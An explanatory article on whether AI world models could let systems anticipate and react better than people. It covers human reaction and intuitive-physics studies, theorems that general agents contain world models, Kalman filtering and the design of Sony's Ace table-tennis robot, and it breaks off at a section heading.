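# Could a world model let an AI system anticipate and react better than people, and what would it take to build one?

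## What is a world model, and what would it mean to anticipate and react better than a person?

A world model is an internal model that predicts how an environment will change and what an action would do to it. In artificial intelligence (AI), the term usually means a neural network that has learned to make such predictions from video, sensor recordings or records of past actions and their results. *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford University policy brief, describes one use that developers hope for. As a wildfire approaches a suburb, the commander could test evacuation plans on a single model of the roads, hospitals and power grid before issuing an order.

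Hopes like this rest on a stronger claim, that an AI system with an accurate enough world model would anticipate events and respond to them better than people do. Nobody has built the wildfire system. Google DeepMind, Nvidia, World Labs and others are working on general world models, but Zhang and colleagues still consider it a research problem to build a model that reliably predicts physical consequences across varied real settings. Machines already beat people at some fast, fixed tasks, often without a general model of the world. Judging the claim therefore depends on what "better" means and how well people already anticipate and react.

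### The loop of observing and acting

For a pedestrian about to cross a road, the *state* is everything about the scene that affects what happens next, such as where the cars are, how fast they are going, whether the road is wet and whether the nearest driver is looking at a phone. She never knows the whole state. She has only an *observation*, which is what she can see and hear from the kerb. A parked van may hide a cyclist, and nobody can see a driver's intentions. Researchers call this incomplete view of the state *partial observability*.

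She then takes an *action*, such as waiting, walking or running. The *transition function* is the rule, usually a probabilistic one, that gives the next state from the current state and the action. Her *policy* is the rule by which she chooses an action from what she has observed. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, writes the loop in three expressions:

$$o_t \sim p(\cdot \mid s_t, e), \qquad a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid h_t, g), \qquad s_{t+1} \sim p(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t, e)$$

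The sign $\sim$ marks a random draw from a probability distribution. At time $t$ the state $s_t$ produces an observation $o_t$. The policy $\pi$ picks an action $a_t$, given the task $g$ and the history $h_t$ of all observations and actions so far. The environment $e$, here this particular street, then moves to the state $s_{t+1}$. The policy needs the history because it takes two glances to tell a car's speed.

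A world model is the agent's own estimate of the third expression. Suppose a car is 60 metres away, travelling at 50 km/h, and will arrive in about 4.3 seconds. Crossing the road takes 5 seconds walking at 1.4 metres per second, or 2.8 seconds running at 2.5. *Planning* means comparing the predicted results of several actions, as in this example, and then choosing one. To predict more than one step ahead, the agent feeds each predicted state back into the model to get the next. This chain of predictions is a *rollout*, and its length is the *horizon*.

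Zhu points out that a model has to capture only the properties that matter for its purpose, so the pedestrian's model can leave out the colour of the car. She could even do without explicit prediction and follow a habit, such as never stepping out once a car has passed a certain lamp post. The habit may work well on her own street but could get her killed on a road with faster traffic.

### An old idea with several meanings

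The idea of a world model is older than AI. In *The Nature of Explanation*, the psychologist Craik (1943) proposed that thinking works by modelling. He divided prediction into three steps. A person translates an outside process into words, numbers or other symbols, reasons from those symbols to new ones, and translates the new ones back into events. This lets an engineer find out whether a bridge will carry a train without building bridges and driving trains over them. Craik noted that some machines already did the same, such as Lord Kelvin's tide predictor. Its pulleys and levers look nothing like a tide, but they combine oscillations to reproduce the water level at each moment. Craik thought models were useful because they are cheaper, quicker or more convenient than the real process. He added that any working model must break down somewhere, since it differs from the process it imitates.

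Craik also argued that an organism carrying a "small-scale model" of the world and of its own possible actions can try out alternatives and "react to future situations before they arise". The claim about AI applies much the same idea to machines and adds a comparison with people.

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber brought the term "world model" into machine learning in 1990, using it for neural networks that predicted future observations and helped train an agent. David Ha and Schmidhuber revived it in 2018 with an agent that learned to play a video game inside a simulation generated by its own network.

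The term has since broadened. Zhu finds it applied to models of a system's dynamics, video generators, learned simulators, and networks that predict observations and actions together. Zhang and colleagues sort the field by function. *Renderers* generate images or video of a world, *simulators* model its underlying geometry and physics, and *planners* choose actions in it. A renderer can show an architect a photorealistic hospital wing and be useless for predicting how patients and staff would move through it. Realistic video is therefore weak evidence that a system can predict what will happen. To anticipate better than a person, a system needs a model that correctly predicts the consequences of actions.

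### Four abilities inside one claim

"Anticipating and reacting better" bundles together four things that one can measure separately.

*Latency* is the delay between an event and the agent's response to it. It includes the time taken to sense the event, compute a response and start moving, and for fast tasks it is best measured in milliseconds. *Accuracy* is how closely predictions match what then happens. When predictions are probabilities, accuracy depends partly on whether events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time.

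An accuracy figure means little without a *horizon*, because it is easy to predict where a car will be in a tenth of a second and much harder to predict where it will be in ten seconds. The informative measurement is a curve of accuracy against how far ahead the system predicts, including the point where accuracy drops below what the task needs. *Breadth* is the range of environments and tasks (the $e$ and $g$ in Zhu's notation) over which the other three hold up. Zhu's formal goal for a general agent is high average reward across that range. That average can be high even if the agent fails in rare situations, which are often where anticipation would help most.

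These four abilities have largely separate causes, so a system can lead on one and trail badly on another. Latency comes from cameras, processors and motors, while accuracy and breadth depend much more on what the model has learned and from which data. An airbag controller responds to a crash faster than any driver, but it handles only one kind of event and predicts nothing. A weather model predicts days ahead but covers only the atmosphere. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 generates many kinds of explorable scenes in real time, but Zhang and colleagues note that in the version released in 2025, objects started to move about or disappear after a few minutes. Improving one ability can also worsen another. A longer rollout takes more computing, so an agent that waits for the result reacts later.

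Fast reactions alone do not win contests. Sony's table tennis robot, Ace, is a *narrow tactical system*, a machine built or trained for one fast, well-defined contest or task. It responds in roughly a tenth of the time a skilled player needs. According to Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026), Ace beat elite players in April 2025 but could not outplay professionals, and its wins against seven ranked professionals came only between February and April 2026.

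A comparison also has to specify which person the system is compared with and what that person can see. Beating the average driver is easier than beating a rally driver. And a car with radar may detect a pedestrian in fog before its driver does because radar works in fog, even if the car is no better at predicting what the pedestrian will do.

### How fast people react

Table tennis players are a good baseline because they train for speed from childhood. The usual figure for their reaction time, 232 milliseconds, comes from *The Speed of Neural Visual Motion Perception and Processing Determines the Visuomotor Reaction Time* (Hülsdünker, Ostermann and Mierau, 2019). The study tested 37 highly trained juniors from 23 countries, with a mean age of 13.5. Each player sat in a dark room and pressed a button with the index finger as soon as a pattern on a screen began to move. The gap between trials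 varied at random from 2 to 6 seconds, so the players could not predict when the pattern would move.

The average delay was 232 milliseconds with the fast-moving pattern and 258 with a slower one. Electrodes showed that muscle activity began at 181 milliseconds in the fast condition, so most of the delay passed before the muscles became active.

The figure covers only teenagers making the simplest possible response, pressing one button with one finger, with no decision to make. Returning a ball should take longer, because the player has to choose a stroke and swing a racket.

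A table tennis table is 2.74 metres long, and a ball at 20 metres per second covers that distance in 137 milliseconds. If a player waited to see the ball coming, it would cross the table before their muscles began to act. Players have a little more time than this, because air slows the ball and they stand back from the table. Two metres of extra distance would add 100 milliseconds at constant speed, for a total of 237. Reacting with a button press takes 232 milliseconds, which would leave 5 for the entire stroke. Even at half the speed, a ball takes 274 milliseconds to cross the table, only 42 more than the button press.

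Good players do return such balls, so they must start moving based on a prediction. An agent has to predict at least as far ahead as its latency plus the time its movement takes. Someone who needs 232 milliseconds to respond and perhaps as long again to swing must aim for where the ball will be nearly half a second from now. A machine with a tenth of the latency and a fast enough arm can act on much more recent information, so it doesn't need to predict as far ahead. Faster reactions can partly make up for worse prediction, and vice versa, so we can't tell from a win in a fast game alone which of the two produced it.

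### How people predict

Cricket batsmen make this kind of prediction. Michael Land, a neuroscientist, and Peter McLeod, an experimental psychologist, fitted head-mounted cameras to three batsmen: a professional, a good amateur and a weekend enthusiast. A bowling machine delivered balls at 50 miles per hour. Within 200 milliseconds of the ball's release, all three had taken their eyes off it and were looking ahead to where they expected it to bounce, according to the University of Sussex's *Scientists Discover How Batsmen Hit The Fast Ones* (2000). The professional's gaze got there sooner, and the weakest player followed the ball for longer.

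The standard explanation had been that batsmen judge a ball's approach from how quickly its image grows. Land objected that this cannot work in cricket, because the ball arrives in an arc and changes speed when it bounces. A batsman has to know how a bounce changes a ball's motion, which is a small piece of the transition function. Land and McLeod concluded that professionals know this piece better than amateurs do.

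Three players is a very small sample, and a later experiment only partly supports the finding. In *Predictive eye movements when hitting a bouncing ball*, researchers tracked the eyes of 23 novices as they tried to hit virtual tennis balls. The novices' eyes jumped ahead of the ball shortly before the bounce in two-thirds of trials, but landed several degrees above the bounce point.

How the mind makes such predictions is harder to establish. Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum (2013), in *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding*, argued that people run something like the physics software of a video game, except that it is approximate and allows for uncertainty. In their first experiment, 13 people looked at pictures of 60 towers, each made of ten blocks, and rated how likely each tower was to fall. The researchers then ran a physics simulator many times on the same towers. For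 each run, they shifted the blocks by a small random amount, typically a fifth of the length of a block's shorter side, and added a force about as strong as a light tap.

The average ratings had a correlation of 0.92 with this noisy simulation, but only 0.64 with an exact simulation that had every block in its true position. One tower was delicately balanced and would not have fallen. People rated it among the least stable, and it also ranked among the least stable in the noisy simulation, because almost any small shift brings it down.

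The same people correctly predicted the outcome only 66% of the time, and neither feedback nor practice improved their accuracy. Battaglia and colleagues caution that everyday objects are usually more clearly stable or unstable than these towers, so 66% probably understates how well people predict in everyday life. The result does show that human accuracy drops quickly when the outcome depends on fine detail.

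Simulation alone cannot explain how people predict physical events either. Smith, Battaglia and Tenenbaum (2023), in *Integrating Heuristic and Simulation-Based Reasoning in Intuitive Physics*, found that people judging balance beams mix simulation with simple rules. People also make errors that an accurate internal simulator should not make. The review *Grounding Intuitive Physics in Perceptual Experience* cites evidence that laypeople overestimate how much an object's mass affects the speed of its fall, even when they can handle the object first.

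People seem able to imagine the motion of only one object at a time. In *The capacity limits of moving objects in the imagination*, Balaban and Ullman (2025) ran nine experiments with 313 participants, who watched one or two balls bounce across a screen and vanish, then continued the motion in their minds and indicated when each ball would land. Their estimates were fairly accurate with one ball but much less accurate with two. A model in which people finish imagining one ball's motion before starting on the other fitted the answers better than a model in which they imagine both at once. People did somewhat better when the balls clearly moved as a group, and simplifying the physics did not remove the effect. In the Harvard Gazette's *Researchers uncover surprising limit on human imagination* (2025), Ullman said that offering people money for correct answers made no apparent difference. The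 two researchers had expected a limit of three or four objects.

This result seems to conflict with the falling-tower study, where the simulator that matched people's ratings moved ten blocks at once. The mind may treat a collapsing tower as a single object. Or people may reach similar answers by a method that takes less computation, which Battaglia and colleagues thought likely. We can't tell from the matching ratings alone how the brain produced its answers.

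The limit applies to motion that people have to imagine. Participants did far better when both balls stayed in view until they landed, and a goalkeeper or a driver can usually see what is coming. People have trouble when two moving things disappear from view at the same time, such as a cyclist and a running child passing behind the parked van.

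## Why would an accurate model help, and can an agent do without one?

A machine that could track both the cyclist and the child behind the van would predict the next few seconds better than the pedestrian can, but that helps only if the prediction leads to a better action. A world model can help an agent choose actions in three ways. The agent can test an action in the model first, instead of in the street, where one mistake may be fatal. It can reuse the model when its goal changes, because cars brake the same way whatever the pedestrian wants. And it can prepare a response to an event before it happens.

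### A choice that reverses at two steps

An ambulance reaches a junction on its way to a hospital. The main road is faster at first, but it leads to a level crossing that has a 70% chance of being closed at this time of day. If it is closed, the ambulance makes no progress in the second minute. The side road is slow for a minute and then joins a clear dual carriageway.

| Route | First minute | Second minute, on average | Total |
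|---|---|---|---|
| Main road | 900 m | 0.3 × 900 = 270 m | 1,170 m |
| Side road | 600 m | 900 m | 1,500 m |

A driver who looks one minute ahead takes the main road, but one who looks two minutes ahead takes the side road and gets 330 metres further on average.

This only works if the model is accurate enough to rank the two roads correctly. The routes take equally long on average when the probability that the crossing is closed is one third. The true probability is 0.7, so an estimate of 0.5 is well off but still leads to the right choice, while an estimate of 0.2 leads to the wrong one. The forecast also has to arrive in time. If the crew waits for it at the junction, the ambulance loses 15 metres of travel each second, and after 22 seconds the whole gain is gone. The crew must also be able to act on the forecast. If the main road were the only road, knowing about the crossing would not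 get the ambulance to the hospital any sooner.

Suppose the dispatcher now sends the ambulance to a different hospital. A driver who knows the roads and the crossing can work out a new route at once. A driver who has only learned the turns to the old hospital by trial and error has to start again. Researchers call learning *model-based* if it uses an explicit world model, and *model-free* if trial and error trains the policy directly.

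The crew can also decide in advance which street to turn into if the barriers start to come down. The only delay is then the time it takes to notice the barriers and turn the wheel. This could matter a great deal in fast tasks, where choosing a response adds to the reaction time. Preparation works only for events that the model includes, so a crew that had never considered a fallen tree would have no response ready for one.

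### The world as its own best model

In 1991 Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued that an agent can do without a model of the world because the world is its own best model. A robot that can look at a doorway whenever it needs to has little use for a stored description of it, which may be out of date.

Part of the evidence came from robots that did build models. Brooks, in *Intelligence Without Reason* (1991), discussed Shakey, built in the late 1960s at the research institute SRI, the Cart at Stanford, and Hilare in Toulouse. Each sensed its surroundings, built a two- or three-dimensional model of them, and planned a path inside the model. Although the designers used the most powerful computers they had and specially prepared surroundings in which almost nothing moved, the robots were extremely slow. They spent most of their computing time on perception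 and model-building, and little on planning. The only things that moved around the Cart were shadows, which shifted with the sun over a long run, and even these disrupted its estimate of its own position.

Brooks's group instead built robots from simple circuits that linked sensors to behaviour fairly directly. In *Intelligence Without Reason*, Brooks concluded that complete internal models of the outside world are impossible to obtain, and that an agent doesn't need them to act competently. This conclusion still allows a robot to have a partial model that covers only what its task requires. Brooks remarked that critics often took the earlier essay "Intelligence without Representation" to reject internal representation of any kind. A later historical review, also called *Intelligence without Representation*, quotes the passage.

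The slowness of those robots is weak evidence today because computers are so much faster. Whether an agent needs a model is a separate question, and the best case for doing without one comes from people catching balls.

### Catching a ball without predicting where it lands

A baseball fielder would have to allow for air resistance, wind and spin to calculate where a fly ball will land. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer proposed that fielders use a much simpler rule, the *gaze heuristic*. They fix their eyes on the ball, start running, and adjust their speed to keep the angle of their gaze constant.

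A more exact relative of this rule, which Chapman published in 1968, shows why such a thing can work. Let a ball fly horizontally at speed $u$ and stay in the air for a time $T$. Without air resistance, its height at time $t$ is $\tfrac{g}{2}\,t(T-t)$, where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. A fielder already standing at the landing point is a horizontal distance $u(T-t)$ from the ball, and so sees it at an elevation angle $\alpha$ with

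$$\tan\alpha = \frac{\tfrac{g}{2}\,t(T-t)}{u(T-t)} = \frac{g}{2u}\,t$$

The tangent grows at a steady rate for a fielder standing where the ball will land. It grows faster and faster if the fielder is too far forward, because the ball will pass overhead. If the fielder is too far back, its growth slows and then reverses. The fielder runs back when the rise speeds up and runs in when it slows, without needing to know $g$, $u$ or $T$. Wind and spin alter the flight, but the fielder corrects for them by continuing to watch the ball.

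*Catching heuristics are optimal control policies* (Belousov, Neumann and colleagues, 2016) complicates this apparently clear support for Brooks by simulating a catcher that does have a model. The catcher predicted the ball's flight, allowed for its own uncertainty, and replanned its movements at every time step, aiming to reach the ball with little effort and little uncertainty. The researchers set its running ability from Usain Bolt's sprint data, made it slower when running backwards, and made its view of the ball less precise as the ball moved away from the centre of its gaze.

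They then gave it a task from an experiment with people, in which a ball flew 15 metres in 3 seconds and the catcher started about 6 metres from where it would land. Nobody had programmed any catching rule into the simulation. Even with all distances doubled, its movements fitted four rules from the research literature, including Chapman's, about as closely as people's had.

The rules failed when the ball was going over the catcher's head and running backwards was too slow. The best plan then was to turn away from the ball, sprint, and look round again later. While its back was turned, the catcher could rely only on its prediction. Belousov and colleagues also varied the reaction delay and the reliability of the predictions. The catcher relied most on prediction when the delay was long compared with the flight and its predictions were reliable. An outfielder's delay of about 200 milliseconds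 may be only a fifteenth of a 3-second flight. A baseball catcher crouching behind the batter often has only a fraction of a second, much like the cricket batsmen who looked ahead to the bounce.

A fielder with a model would run the same way as one using the heuristic, so we can't tell from the running whether a fielder has a model. For an agent that can watch the ball throughout and is quick enough to keep up with it, the heuristic works almost as well as a model. But it serves only one goal, catching the ball. A fielder who had only this rule could not tell a teammate where the ball was going to land.

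### A theorem that credits a doorstop with a model

Others have tried to prove that no successful agent can do without a model. In 1970, Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby, who worked on control theory, published "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system." A *regulator* is anything that keeps a system in a desired condition, as a thermostat does with a room. They concluded that the only sensible way to design a regulator is to start by building a model of the system.

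Conant and Ashby's proof does not establish what their title claims. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, note that it covers only regulators that are not "unnecessarily complex". Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, have a more basic objection. On their reading, Conant and Ashby proved that, under several strong assumptions, a regulator that makes its environment as orderly as possible must choose its actions deterministically. Conant and Ashby then called that rule for choosing actions a model, so a regulator that took the same action in every state would satisfy their theorem.

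Virgo and colleagues repaired the theorem by changing what "model" means. They start from a set $G$ of acceptable combinations of agent state and environment state, for example all those in which a room is between 19°C and 25°C. The agent is a good regulator if $G$ contains some non-empty set $R$ that the combined system never leaves once it is inside. For each internal state $x$ of the agent, an observer can then list the environment states $y$ that go with it:

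$$\psi(x) = \{\, y : (x,y) \in R \,\}$$

The observer treats this list as the agent's belief about the environment. Virgo and colleagues proved that such beliefs always change consistently as the agent acts and senses, like those of a reasoner who sometimes forgets details, so in this sense every good regulator has a model.

A doorstop also has a model in this sense. It has only one internal state, so the observer always assigns it the same "belief", that the door is in an acceptable position and will stay in one. Virgo and colleagues accept this consequence and call the model trivial. They contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose beliefs change with each clue. They also reject Conant and Ashby's advice to designers, and stress that the observer supplies part of the model by deciding what counts as the agent and as its goal.

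Keeping a system within bounds is evidently too low a standard for judging whether an agent needs a model, since the doorstop meets it by doing one easy job. An agent that can pursue many different and much longer goals is harder to explain without a model. Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked what such an agent must know.

### How either-or goals reveal what an agent knows

Richens and colleagues assume a simple world with a finite number of states and at least two actions, where the agent can get from any state to any other. The transition probabilities never change, and the agent sees the whole state. The agent's policy is deterministic, so the same history and goal always lead to the same action.

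The goals consist of requirements that something be true now, at the next step or eventually. Requirements can form a sequence, and a goal's *depth*, $n$, is the length of its longest sequence. A goal can also include alternative sequences, joined by "or". For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine through a fixed series of operations or find an engineer and report the fault.

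The agent also has to be good at these goals. For every goal up to depth $n$,

$$P(\text{agent succeeds}) \;\ge\; (1-\delta)\times P(\text{best possible agent succeeds})$$

An agent with $\delta = 0$ is optimal, and one with $\delta = 0.2$ succeeds at least 80% as often as an optimal agent. The theorem assumes nothing about how the agent learned or what is inside it, so it also applies to a model-free neural network.

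Imagine that an outsider wants to find out how often a sticky door opens when the agent pushes it. The outsider cannot look inside the agent but can set it goals and watch what it does. One such goal offers two ways to succeed at ten pushes:

- press a red button first, and then have the door open at most $k$ times, or
- press a blue button first, and then have the door open more than $k$ times.

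Pressing a button only commits the agent to a choice at the start; it doesn't affect the door. If the door opens with probability 0.6, the chance that it opens more than five times in ten is 63%, and the chance of more than six is 38%. The best possible agent therefore presses blue when $k$ is 5 and red when $k$ is 6. The outsider raises $k$ one step at a time, notes where the agent switches, and learns that the door opens about six times in ten. An agent with a badly wrong idea of how often the door opens would switch at the wrong $k$ and so fail more often than its $\delta$ allows.

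An agent with $\delta$ above zero may choose the less likely alternative when the two are close in probability, which makes the switching point harder to locate precisely. More attempts make it easier. A goal with $N$ attempts has a depth of $2N+1$, because each attempt takes two steps, returning to the door and obtaining a particular result, and the button press adds one more.

### How accurate the hidden model must be

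The outsider can repeat this for every state, action and outcome, and so reconstruct the whole transition function. Richens and colleagues' Theorem 1 limits the error. If $P$ is the true probability of a transition and $\hat{P}$ is the estimate recovered from the agent's choices, then

$$\left|\hat{P} - P\right| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For an event with $P = 0.5$ and an agent with $\delta = 0$, this gives

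$$n = 51:\ \sqrt{\frac{0.5}{50}} = 0.1 \qquad\qquad n = 5{,}001:\ \sqrt{\frac{0.5}{5{,}000}} = 0.01$$

The two depths correspond to 25 and 2,500 attempts. A tenfold gain in guaranteed accuracy takes goals about a hundred times as deep. Even a fairly unreliable agent can meet the looser bound. With $\delta = 0.9$, the agent might succeed only a tenth as often as the best agent, but if it maintains that rate up to depth 501, the bound is again 0.1.

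The bound is much less useful for rare events. If $P = 0.01$, $n = 51$ and $\delta = 0$, the permitted error is about 0.02, twice the probability. An agent could treat a one-in-a-hundred event as impossible and stay within the bound. An agent can thus be very capable by this standard and still know nothing about the rare accidents that people most want it to anticipate.

Richens and colleagues conclude that any general agent must have a world model. Developers can leave the model out of the design, but if training succeeds, the agent will have learned one anyway. The proof also supports the claim that an agent can reuse a model for new goals. It assumes only that the agent is competent at a small set of either-or goals, and the knowledge behind that competence is in principle enough to plan for any well-defined goal in the same world.

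The restriction "in the same world" is important because a driver may be able to reach any address in one city and be lost in the next. Richens and Tom Everitt showed earlier that an agent able to adapt to a wide enough range of changes in its environment must have learned a *causal* model, one that captures which things cause which others. Richens and colleagues show that adapting to such changes takes strictly more knowledge than handling new goals in an unchanged world.

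### Agents that look one step ahead

The argument fails for agents that care only about what happens immediately after their next action, which Richens and colleagues call *myopic*. They prove in Theorem 2 that even a perfect myopic agent's choices cannot be used to narrow down the transition probabilities. The proof uses a world in which all actions have the same effects. Every choice is then equally good, whether an outcome has a probability of 0.1 or 0.9, so an observer learns nothing about that probability from the agent's choices.

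Similarly, the ambulance driver who looks one minute ahead has to know which road is faster, but not how often the crossing closes. Theorem 1 doesn't apply to Brooks's robots either, as long as they have a few immediate jobs rather than many kinds of long goals. So Brooks can be right about those robots even if Richens and colleagues are right about general agents.

### A test on agents that already had models

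Richens and colleagues tried their method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action in each state had at most five possible outcomes. They trained ten agents for each amount of experience, which ranged from 500 to 10,000 steps of random wandering. They used a simplified version of the either-or goals to estimate the transition probabilities from the agents' choices.

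At depth 50, the average error was 0.157 for the agents with the least experience and 0.034 for those with the most. For the most experienced agents, the error fell from 0.066 at depth 10 to 0.034 at depth 50, but only to 0.031 at depth 600. By then, most of the remaining error probably came from what the agents had learned, and longer goals could not remove it.

At every level of training, the agents failed completely at some goals, so they did not meet the condition of Theorem 1. The method still worked, which suggests that good average performance may be enough in practice. But the experiment is weak evidence about model-free agents, because each agent had built a model from its wandering and chose its actions by planning with it. The researchers used only the agents' choices to recover a model, but they already knew each agent had one. Recovering a model from an agent trained without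 one would have been more informative.

### Random choices and hidden states

Real agents often choose partly at random and rarely see the whole state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both cases.

An agent that knows nothing about the door can choose between the red and blue buttons by tossing a coin. It will succeed at least half as often as the best agent, but its choices will reveal nothing about the door. Cifuentes therefore requires $\delta$ to be below one half. The error still shrinks towards zero as the goals get deeper, but the guarantee is looser than for a deterministic agent. For $P = 0.5$, $\delta = 0$ and 25 attempts, the bound is about 0.18, compared with 0.1 for a deterministic agent.

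Cifuentes also showed that much simpler goals are enough for deterministic agents. The agent chooses between getting an outcome several times in a row and not getting it several times in a row. If the best possible agent would rather bet on seven failures in a row than on one success, but on one success than on eight failures in a row, the probability of success must be between about 0.19 and 0.20.

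The extension to partial observability holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, so that it never knows where it is. This works because Cifuentes defines the goals in terms of the true states. After pressing a button, the agent can wander at random until it reaches the door and pushes it. With no time limit, it eventually will, though it may not notice that it has achieved the goal. It only has to know which alternative is more likely. Cifuentes points out that if the goals referred to what the agent can observe, an optimal agent might not need to know the true probabilities.

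Cifuentes adds that a penalty for taking too long might make the result false. This is a serious gap in the argument that AI could anticipate and react better than people, because reacting well means acting in time. Richens and colleagues' proof also sets no time limit on the agent's return to the door, and no version of the theorem so far covers an agent with only 200 milliseconds to respond.

### Having a model, using it and being able to learn it

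Theorem 1 shows that a general agent's policy contains enough information to reconstruct the transition function. Richens and colleagues note that this does not show the agent uses a model to plan. In principle, a table listing the right action for every history and goal would meet the condition. An outsider could recover the transition probabilities from it, even though nothing in it makes predictions. Such a table would be far too large to build for any interesting world, so a real agent would need something more compact. A predictive model is a natural candidate, but that is a plausible guess about engineering that the theorem does not prove.

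The theorem doesn't show that anyone can train such an agent, either. Richens and colleagues infer that training one is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of its world, and possibly much harder. They expect this to be hard in the real world because it is open-ended, complex and unpredictable, and data about it are limited. Where nobody can learn an accurate enough model, an agent isn't guaranteed to succeed at long tasks, whatever its design. It will have to learn some of what it needs while acting, and it can do that only as fast as the world responds.

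## How do narrow tactical systems react better than people?

Narrow tactical systems mostly don't have to learn in real time, because their builders know the task in advance. The builders write down the physics of the ball or the drone and let the machine practise in a simulator, which leaves it little to work out during the contest. These systems rely mainly on two designs, often in the same machine. A *tracking filter* estimates where something is and where it is heading by repeatedly correcting a simple prediction. A *reactive policy* turns the latest estimate directly into motor commands, without comparing alternatives first.

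### Predicting, measuring and correcting

The standard tracking filter is the Kalman filter, which the engineer Rudolf Kalman published in 1960. Aircraft navigation and air-defence radars use versions of it.

Suppose a racing drone's computer estimates that the drone is 10 metres past a gate and flying at 20 metres per second. The standard deviation (typical error) is 0.2 metres for the position estimate and 2 metres per second for the speed estimate. A tenth of a second later, the camera will supply a new position measurement with a typical error of 0.1 metres.

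The filter first predicts what the camera should find. At 20 metres per second the drone should have reached 10 + 0.1 × 20 = 12 metres. This prediction is less certain than the old estimate, because any error in the speed has had time to grow into an error in position. The variances, which are the squares of the standard deviations, add up:

$$0.2^2 + (0.1 \times 2)^2 + 0.01 = 0.09$$

The last term allows for gusts and anything else the model leaves out. The predicted position therefore has a typical error of 0.3 metres.

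The camera puts the drone at 11.8 metres, 0.2 short of the prediction. The filter settles on a point between the two figures, and the *gain* $K$ determines how far it moves towards the measurement:

$$K = \frac{0.09}{0.09 + 0.1^2} = 0.9, \qquad 12 + 0.9 \times (11.8 - 12) = 11.82$$

If the camera were much worse, with a typical error of 0.9 metres, the gain would be 0.1 and the estimate would move only 2 centimetres.

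The filter also corrects the speed, which no sensor measured. A drone flying slower than estimated falls short of its predicted position, so the shortfall is evidence of a lower speed. Here the gain for speed is 0.1 × 2² ÷ 0.10 = 4, so the speed estimate drops from 20 to 20 − 4 × 0.2 = 19.2 metres per second.

This is a very small world model. Its transition function is little more than "position plus speed times time", and it predicts only as far as the next measurement, so it needs little enough computation to run hundreds of times a second. It works well while the target moves roughly as the model assumes, but if the target swerves, the estimate lags behind until several more measurements correct it.

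### Practising in a simulator

In the fastest recent machines, a small neural network, rather than a filter, chooses the actions. Engineers train it in a simulator by *reinforcement learning*. The network starts by acting almost at random. It receives numerical rewards, for instance for getting closer to the next gate, and a training algorithm adjusts it so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. Engineers then copy the trained network onto the physical machine, a step called *sim-to-real transfer*.

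Researchers call this model-free learning, but the trials take place in a simulator, which is itself a world model that people wrote mostly by hand.

### Where Ace's 20 milliseconds go

Sony's table tennis robot, Ace, is a narrow tactical system whose design Peter Dürr and colleagues at Sony AI published in *Nature* in April 2026. According to Sony AI's *Ace Research Project*, nine ordinary high-speed cameras photograph the ball 200 times a second, and the system calculates the ball's 3D position from their different views.

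Three more cameras measure the ball's spin, which can exceed 9,000 revolutions per minute and changes how the ball flies and bounces. These cameras are event-based sensors, whose pixels register only changes in brightness, so they can capture motion that would blur in a photograph. Moving mirrors and telephoto lenses keep them aimed at the ball, and the system can update its spin estimate up to 700 times a second.

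Ace's total latency is 20.2 milliseconds:

| Step | Time (ms) |
|---|---|
| Take the images | 8.0 |
| Find the ball in them | 1.9 |
| Calculate its position | 0.3 |
| Compute the arm's next movement | 5.0 |
| Send the commands to the motors | 2.0 |
| Motors respond | 3.0 |
| **Total** | **20.2** |

Perception accounts for half of the delay. The 5 milliseconds for computing a movement are a cautious allowance, as the neural network takes only about 0.5 milliseconds. Estimating the spin takes 1.4 milliseconds but runs in parallel with the other steps, so it doesn't add to the delay.

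Sony compares Ace's 20.2 milliseconds with the 232 that young elite players took to press a button. A fairer comparison may be the 181 milliseconds before the players' muscles became active, because Ace's figure also stops at about when its arm starts to respond. By that measure, Ace is still about nine times as fast. In 20.2 milliseconds, a ball at 20 metres per second travels only 40 centimetres.

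The headline figure doesn't include the wait between decisions. Ace's policy makes a decision only every 32 milliseconds, so a change that reaches it just after one decision may have to wait for the next. This brings the worst-case delay to roughly 52 milliseconds, still far less than a person needs to react.

### How Ace learned to hit the ball

Ace learned its strokes entirely in simulation. About 60% of the practice balls came from statistical models of real shots by beginners, coaches and elite players, and the rest from an artificial set that covered a wider range. The policy received the last 15 estimates of the ball's position and spin, the state of the robot's eight joints, and an instruction on where to aim and what spin to apply. It received more reward for returns that were fast or landed near the target, and some reward for a miss if the racket came close to the ball.

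The simulator also imitated the sensors' noise and delay. With perfect measurements, the policy would have learned to rely on information it could never have in a match.

In the simulator, Sony gave the ball's true state to a second network, Ace's *critic*, while the policy received only realistic sensor readings. The critic estimates how much reward an action will eventually bring, and the policy shifts towards actions that the critic scores highly. The policy therefore got accurate feedback on choices it had made from noisy readings, and learned to extract more from them. In Sony AI's *Inside Project Ace* (2026), Dürr recalls not expecting this to work. But the policy learned to combine its sensor readings and anticipate the ball's path without a separately programmed prediction step.

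The critic has no role in a match. Another piece of software does, because a policy that swings a heavy arm at 20 metres per second could wreck the robot. Every 32 milliseconds the policy sets a target for each joint, and an optimiser finds the smoothest way of getting there:

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_3}\ \frac12\sum_{l=0}^{3} u_l^2 \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad x_{l+1} = A x_l + B u_l$$

Here $x_l$ is a joint's position, speed and acceleration, and $u_l$ is its *jerk*, the rate at which its acceleration changes. The matrices $A$ and $B$ describe how a given jerk changes the joint's motion over one 8-millisecond step, and four steps make up the 32 milliseconds. The solution must keep the joint within its limits and end in a state from which the joint can stay within them indefinitely. An arm moving too fast to brake before the end of its rail would fail the second condition.

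The optimiser handles each joint separately, so it can't detect when the arm is about to hit the table. The software therefore also plans how to bring the robot to rest after the movement, and checks both the movement and the stop for collisions. Ace therefore plans with a model during play, but the model covers only its own arm and predicts only a fraction of a second ahead.

### An error that only hard smashes exposed

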